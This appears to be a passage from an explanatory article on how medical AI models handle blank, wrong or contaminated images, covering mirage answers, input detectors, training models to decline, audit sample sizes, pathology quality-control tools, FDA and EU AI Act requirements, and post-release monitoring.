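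According to the prompt, both images came from the same patient, and the two findings could occur in one person, so a model had no reason to reject the pair. But the prompt also included an instruction to describe only what was visible in the photograph, and that description shouldn't depend on the X-ray. A clinic could reduce the problem by having the model describe each image separately before it combines them. This wouldn't remove the errors that the models made with the photograph alone.

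In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make a chest X-ray with an apple inside the chest. They work for Harrison.ai, which develops the radiology model they tested. The model identified the apple as a left breast prosthesis and maintained this answer with high confidence when challenged. A heat map was brightest over the apple, so the model was using the right part of the image and labelling it as the closest thing it had learned.

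Mall and colleagues also tested the model on an X-ray of a hand that Wilhelm Röntgen made in the 1890s, with a question unlike those it normally gets. The model answered correctly with a confidence score of 0.76, compared with about 0.80 or slightly more on ordinary cases. They take this drop as a sign that the score can be lower for unfamiliar inputs. A difference of a few hundredths on one image is very weak evidence for that, and the score stayed high for the apple. They add that their complete system rejects inputs it identifies as out-of-distribution, but give no figures for how well this works.

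### Signs inside the model

A model might also ignore an image that is present, and its answer alone wouldn't reveal this. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of this in the internal numbers of two open models. They labeled a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer, in similar words, with and without the image, and not mirage-like if, without the image, the model replied that it couldn't answer. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the model's internal numbers when the image was present.

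On pairs of slightly reworded questions about the same image, the basic probes were right 57% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, the benchmark and the part of the network, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the responses did worse than the probes. Another type of probe reached 97%, but it used the difference between the model's internal numbers with and without the image. The labels also came from comparing those two runs, which may explain some of that accuracy.

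Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages occur either because the model answers from the wording and disregards the image, or because it forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there. If they are right, removing giveaway wording from questions would reduce only the first kind of mirage. They present this as a hypothesis because they didn't change the model's internal numbers to see whether its answers changed.

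### Rejecting the input or training the model to decline

One remedy is a separate detector that compares the image with the question. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. The detector measures how closely the best-matching parts of the image fit the question at each layer of CLIP. For a suitable image, the match should grow stronger in later layers.

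They tested the detector with 14 multimodal models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, on equal numbers of suitable, blank, same-field and other-field images. Mirage rates were 57.3% to 75.0% without the detector and 7.5% with it. These are shares of all inputs, three quarters of which were unsuitable, so a model with a rate of 75.0% never declined an unsuitable image. As a share of unsuitable images, the rates were 76% to 100% without the detector and 10% with it.

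The detector also rejects some suitable images. It correctly classified 83.5% of inputs as suitable, unrelated or blank. Unsuitable images that it accepted made up 7.5% of all inputs, and other errors made up 9%. If those other errors were all suitable images that it rejected, it rejected 36% of the suitable images. The true share is lower if it sometimes confused blank images with unrelated ones.

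Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, change the model instead. They argue that ordinary training gives a model little reason to use the image when the question already suggests the answer. For a question $Q$, image $V$ and answer $A$, the most that the image can reduce the average training loss is

$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V)$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty about the answer. If the wording of a yes-or-no question makes one answer 90% likely, the uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so even perfect use of the image gains only that much. Ordinary training data also contain no questions with blank or wrong images, so nothing in training determines how the model should respond to them.

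The method first trains the part of the model that connects images to language to match each question with its own image. It then trains the language part on four versions of each question: one with the right image, one with a blank image, one with a wrong image from the same field and one with a wrong image from another field. The model should decline to answer the last three. Across 15 training runs on ten open models, mirage rates on unsuitable images fell from 0.450–0.882 to 0.029–0.181. The table gives the average of four runs on one of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

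| Image | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirage rate | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, another field | Mirage rate | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same field | Mirage rate | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right image | Wrongly declined | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The improvement is smallest for wrong images from the same field, which are also the hardest for people to judge. Two human annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 such cases, compared with 13 of 140 cases with blank images. The absolute mirage rates are probably too high throughout, because the AI judge flagged many responses that the annotators did not.

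The share of valid images that the model declined varied widely between runs that differed only in their random starting point. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%. One run on InternVL3-8B declined 44.3%, and its accuracy fell from 53% to 36%. A developer would have to measure this share for each trained copy, though adjusting after training how readily the model declines can recover some of the loss.

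Ahmed and colleagues also show why evaluators should run every version of the removal test. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with only right and blank images, it stopped producing mirages for blank images but produced them for 91.6% of wrong ones. Testing only blank images would have made the problem look solved. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images also didn't help much, leaving the overall mirage rate at 77%.

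On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a separate detector that used a network similar to CLIP matched the trained model's mirage rate and wrongly refused about as many images. The trained model answered 45% of the valid questions correctly, compared with 38% with the detector and 55% with neither remedy. These were all open models of modest size, so the results don't show what the same training would do for the strongest models of late 2026.

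### Silence and noise in speech recognition

Speech recognition programs can similarly produce fluent sentences from silence, music or background noise. The removal test is easier to score here, because any word in the transcript of a recording without speech is an error. An evaluator can insert pauses and room noise of various lengths into a recording that the program transcribes correctly, then count the words that appear where nobody spoke.

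## How large must an audit be, and what does rejecting inputs cost in use?

Suppose an evaluator adds air bubbles to 50 slides that a system reads correctly, and the system gets all 50 right again. Its true failure rate on such slides could still be almost 6%. A system that fails on a share $p$ of them passes $n$ independent slides in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The evaluator can rule out, with 95% confidence, any $p$ that makes this probability smaller than 5%. The upper bound therefore solves

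$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{which gives}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 slides without a failure, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000. A system that handles air bubbles may still fail on threads, so the evaluator needs 300 slides for each type of artifact, or 1,800 for six types. A single failure among 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. An evaluator who wants to allow for one failure and still rule out a rate above 1% needs about 475 slides, and should choose that number before starting.

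The slides also have to be independent. If fragments from the same contaminant slide always succeed or fail together, 300 fragments from ten slides count as only ten cases, and the bound is 26% instead of 1%. Counted this way, the Northwestern study's single bladder slide is one case. Real fragments from the same slide are probably partly correlated, which would put the bound between 1% and 26%.

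### How common contaminated slides are

Irmakci and colleagues cite reports of contaminants on up to 3% of slides, with 0.4% of the contaminants judged to have a high risk of causing a misdiagnosis. Their institution makes about a million slides a year, so they expect 30,000 contaminated slides, 120 of them high-risk.

The estimate of 120 high-risk slides per million is probably too high. Its two percentages match figures from different halves of *Extraneous tissue in surgical pathology*, a survey 275 laboratories carried out in 1994 for the College of American Pathologists. In the prospective half, the laboratories found contaminants on 0.6% of slides and judged 0.4% of those to cause severe diagnostic difficulty. In the retrospective half, the figures were 2.9% and 0.1%. Each half gives fewer than 30 high-risk slides per million. Neither rate is precise, because only about eight slides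 in the first half and one or two in the second were severe cases.

The two contamination rates differ almost fivefold, perhaps because people looking back through slides noted fragments that a working pathologist would ignore. In the prospective half, 59.5% of contaminants lay near the tissue used for diagnosis, compared with 25.3% in the retrospective half. The retrospective rate of 2.9% is more relevant for a model with basic attention pooling, which does not use location.

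A bigger problem is that the severity ratings describe what confuses a pathologist. In a review of 276 legal cases over misdiagnosis, which Irmakci and colleagues also cite, only one case involved a floater. But an ordinary-looking scrap of bladder tumor can make a model report prostate cancer, so far more than 120 slides could be dangerous to a model.

Evaluators add contaminants on purpose because contaminated slides are rare in ordinary work. Collecting 300 of them would mean searching 10,000 slides at a 3% contamination rate, or 50,000 at 0.6%. Collecting 300 high-risk ones would mean searching at least 2.5 million.

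Contamination has persisted in the years since the survey. *Measurement of stainer bath contamination and evaluation of common mitigation strategies*, a study of laboratories around the world, found stray tissue in the staining baths of every participating laboratory. On average, each staining machine held fragments of eight kinds of tissue. An evaluator could examine a laboratory's own baths to decide which contaminants to test.

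### The price of a false alarm

A detector that screens the model's inputs might accept 95% of clean slides and catch 70% of contaminated ones (an FPR95 of 30%). If 3% of a million slides are contaminated, the detector flags 21,000 of the 30,000 contaminated slides and 48,500 of the 970,000 clean ones, so 30% of its 69,500 flags are correct. If 0.6% are contaminated, it raises 53,900 flags, and only 8% are correct.

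A different threshold changes how many contaminated slides the detector catches and how many clean slides it rejects. The table assumes that the detector's scores for clean and contaminated slides follow two bell curves of equal width.

| Clean slides accepted | Contaminated slides caught | Total flags | Share of flags that are real | Contaminated slides missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 121,300 | 20% | 5,700 |
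| 95% | 70% | 69,500 | 30% | 9,000 |
| 99% | 44% | 22,900 | 58% | 16,800 |
| 99.9% | 18% | 6,370 | 85% | 24,600 |

To choose a threshold, a laboratory should look at the extra flags that each step adds. Going from 99% to 95% adds 46,600 flags, of which about one in six is real. Going from 95% to 90% adds 51,800, of which only one in 16 is real. If the 120 high-risk slides are caught at the same rate as the others, that last step catches 13 more of them and requires about 3,900 reviews for each one. At a minute per review, finding one such slide takes 65 hours, and the pathologist might have read it correctly anyway.

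Both assumptions overstate the detector's performance. These bell curves correspond to an AUROC of about 94%, but the highest AUROC that Mahalanobis distance reached on rulers and ultrasound annotations was 77%. High-risk contaminants are also likely to be harder to detect than the rest, because a fragment that confuses a pathologist tends to look as if it belongs on the slide.

### Checks that run before the model

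Most existing quality-control software checks images for defects, and some also attempts to repair them. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025), in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, describe AutoQC, which they developed and tested on X-rays from 39 centers in seven countries. Each of its four stages standardizes the image for the next and marks unsuitable images for review or exclusion. The software also crops empty borders and paints over text and side markers, features that COVID-19 models had used as shortcuts.

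AutoQC removed every annotation from 88.5% of the test images, and another 8.9% had none to remove. In about 0.5% of images, it wrongly painted over part of the lungs because of jewelry or metal on clothing. Selby and colleagues also trained networks to recognize the direction of the X-ray beam. A network trained on the original images became significantly less accurate when the text was removed, while networks trained on cleaned images did well with or without the text.

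The check for poor image quality was much weaker. It accepted 96.7% of good images but caught only 34.0% of bad ones, mainly because it missed scratches and dead pixels. When the researchers left out images with those two defects, it caught 100% of the bad ones. This shows that the check works on the defects it could recognize, such as blur and low contrast, but its failure on scratches is a better guide to how it would handle a defect nobody has thought of. The confidence interval for the 100% figure, 97% to 100%, is about what 120 images without a miss would give.

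Relying on the file's description instead of the image would be unsafe. The field that Selby and colleagues checked contained the direction of view in only 56.5% of the files, and using it would have misidentified a side view as a frontal one in 2.9% of those.

In *Equipping computational pathology systems with artifact processing pipelines*, Kanwal, Khoraminia and colleagues (2024) trained a separate network for each of five artifacts: damaged tissue, blur, folds, air bubbles and stray blood. They combined the networks' outputs and set the threshold to miss as few artifacts as possible. On data from outside the training set, the system had a sensitivity of 97.9% and an F1 score of 86.2%. It deletes the flagged patches before the diagnostic model runs. This might protect a placenta model from loose blood, but it could also delete the clots that the model is supposed to find, so a laboratory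 would have to test the filter and the model together.

In *GrandQC adaptation as an artificial intelligence tool for quantitative artifact detection*, Borrecho, Nina and colleagues (2026) ran GrandQC on all 544 biopsy slides that a laboratory in Coimbra, Portugal, had scanned on one randomly chosen day. It found at least one pixel of artifact on 97.1% of them, so flagging every slide with an artifact would have been useless. The researchers instead flagged slides on which artifacts covered more than 10% of the tissue, which left 67 slides (12.3%) for a technician to review. Only one of the day's slides needed rescanning, because of an error in stitching the image together.

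The laboratory had scanned the 544 slides before any pathologist could write on them, and a manual check confirmed that none had pen marks, so any pen mark GrandQC reported was a false alarm. It reported pen marks on 454 slides, apparently mistaking burned tissue edges and surgical ink for pen. When any detection counted as a flag, GrandQC correctly cleared 16.5% of slides. When detections covering less than 1% of the tissue were ignored, it cleared 89.3%, with a confidence interval of 86.4% to 91.8%. Even at the better rate, it would falsely report pen marks on about 107,000 of every million slides without them.

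False alarms also add up across checks. If a laboratory runs five independent checks and each accepts 95% of clean slides, only 77% of clean slides pass all five.

It is unknown how many bad slides GrandQC missed, because nobody independently labeled the other artifacts. Neither pathology tool has a category for another patient's tissue, so both would probably classify a floater as good tissue if it was flat, sharp and well stained.

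### Screening out the wrong kind of image

Inputs that are wrong as a whole are much easier to catch. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from a company that sells software for reading photographs of the retina, compared two ways to screen out other images, such as X-rays, skin photographs and other kinds of eye scan. One was a simple classifier that uses 39 hand-designed features, including how round the bright area is and whether the corners are dark, and the other was a ResNet-18 network. Both had an AUROC of 1.000 on 61,143 images.

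The paper recommends the simple classifier because it took 31 milliseconds per image, compared with 183 for the network. But 173 of those 183 milliseconds went to loading the image and the network. A hospital server would normally load the network once and keep it in memory. Without the loading step, the network took 10 milliseconds and the simple classifier took 16. A better argument for the simple classifier is that a person can understand why it rejected an image.

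The perfect score is weak evidence of how the classifiers would handle kinds of image that were absent from training. Both learned from labeled foreign images, and the paper lists the same skin and endoscopy collections in its training data and its external test data, although it also states that the external data were not used in training. Only 597 of the 15,234 external images were good photographs of the retina. An accuracy of 99.9% would mean about 15 errors, and if all of them fell on those photographs, 2.5% of valid photographs would be rejected.

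A screen like this takes few resources and is worth having. It would stop a chest X-ray from getting a diagnosis of eye disease, but it would accept a retinal photograph taken with dust on the lens or one from the wrong patient.

### Who reviews the rejected inputs?

A patient whose slide is rejected still needs a diagnosis. The laboratory can rescan the slide, cut a new section, or have a pathologist read the slide without the model. In Coimbra, the flagged slides went to a technician. Selby and colleagues built AutoQC to clean up research datasets and plan to study its benefits in deployment. They insist that radiologists must stay involved.

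Irmakci and colleagues describe screening slides for contaminants as "fraught", whether people or another model do it. Laboratories want AI because they have too few pathologists, so adding human work defeats the purpose. A screening model would have to recognize every tissue with every disease without rejecting rare forms of the disease in question, and a model that could do this would make the single-purpose model unnecessary.

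The first objection depends on how many slides are flagged. In the example above, people would see 7% of slides, whereas having them screen every slide would be self-defeating. The second objection holds for a perfect screener, but one that recognizes only bladder, bowel and a few other common contaminants would still be useful, and it doesn't need to diagnose anything. Irmakci and colleagues suggest training models against high-risk contaminants. Their argument about rare disease is stronger, so a flag should send the slide to a person and never delete tissue without anyone knowing.

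### What regulators require

In the United States, the most relevant document is the Food and Drug Administration's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which covers what manufacturers should submit when they seek to market a device that uses AI. It includes chapters on validation and on monitoring performance after release. The FDA issued it as a draft on January 7, 2025, and it was still a draft in late 2026. The agency's list of planned guidance puts the final version in the lower-priority of two groups. In FDA guidance, "should" means that something is recommended but not required, so even the final version couldn't oblige a manufacturer to test foreign inputs. But the agency decides what testing to expect based on each device's risk, so it could still ask for such a test in a particular case.

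The FDA's related document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is final, but it covers changes a manufacturer plans to make to a device.

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices built on generative AI and took comments until October 19. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency considers it impractical to test every conceivable input and is exploring an approach modeled on how doctors qualify. A device would first have to pass benchmarks of knowledge and safe behavior, then perform well under realistic clinical conditions. One option is shadow deployment, in which the device runs on real cases but nobody acts on its answers. This would expose the device to real artifacts as often as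 they occur in practice, so it would encounter very few cases with rare contaminants.

The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the robustness requirements of the EU's AI Act, which is binding law. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Where appropriate, they must also have measures against inputs designed to cause a mistake. A stray piece of tissue is arguably a fault in the environment, so a manufacturer would find it hard to justify ignoring contamination. But the article doesn't specify a test on foreign inputs, a sample size or a pass mark.

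Technical standards could supply those details, and a system that meets an official standard counts as complying with the matching part of the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline shows that only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared as of October 2026, and it covers quality management.

Article 15 also doesn't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says that a system on the market before the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterward. A pathology model that goes on sale in 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 15 for years.

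### Monitoring after release

An audit before release tests only the artifacts its designers thought of, at rates they assumed. Monitoring after release can check whether other artifacts occur and whether the assumed rates were right. Under the amended AI Act, providers are still expected to plan for this monitoring, though Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that they no longer have to follow an official template.

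The simplest thing to monitor is the number of flags. A laboratory with a million slides a year handles about 20,000 a week, so the detector above would raise about 1,390 flags a week, give or take 70. If contamination doubled to 6%, the count would rise to 1,780, far outside the normal range. But it would rise almost as much if a new batch of stain made the detector reject 7% of clean slides instead of 5%. To tell these cases apart, the laboratory needs to record whether reviewers confirm each flag, since 47% of flags are real in the first case and only 24% in the second.

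Counting each artifact separately is even more informative. According to Borrecho and colleagues, folds usually come from cutting the tissue and air bubbles from mounting the cover glass, so a laboratory that sees a rise in either knows which step to check. Some laboratories may have to start keeping records, since 24% of those in the 1994 survey kept no record of stray tissue.

The flagged slides don't include the ones the detector misses, so someone also has to examine a random sample of accepted slides. In the example, about 1% of accepted slides are contaminated, so a monthly sample of 300 would contain about three contaminated slides. If the detector stopped working entirely, the sample would contain about nine.

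The laboratory can also run the insertion test in reverse, by deleting the foreign patches each time a reviewer confirms a contaminant. With 21,000 confirmed contaminants a year, it would have 300 real cases in less than a week, though collecting 300 of any one tissue would take longer. These cases would all be contaminants that the detector can detect, since any others would turn up only in the random samples, at about three a month.
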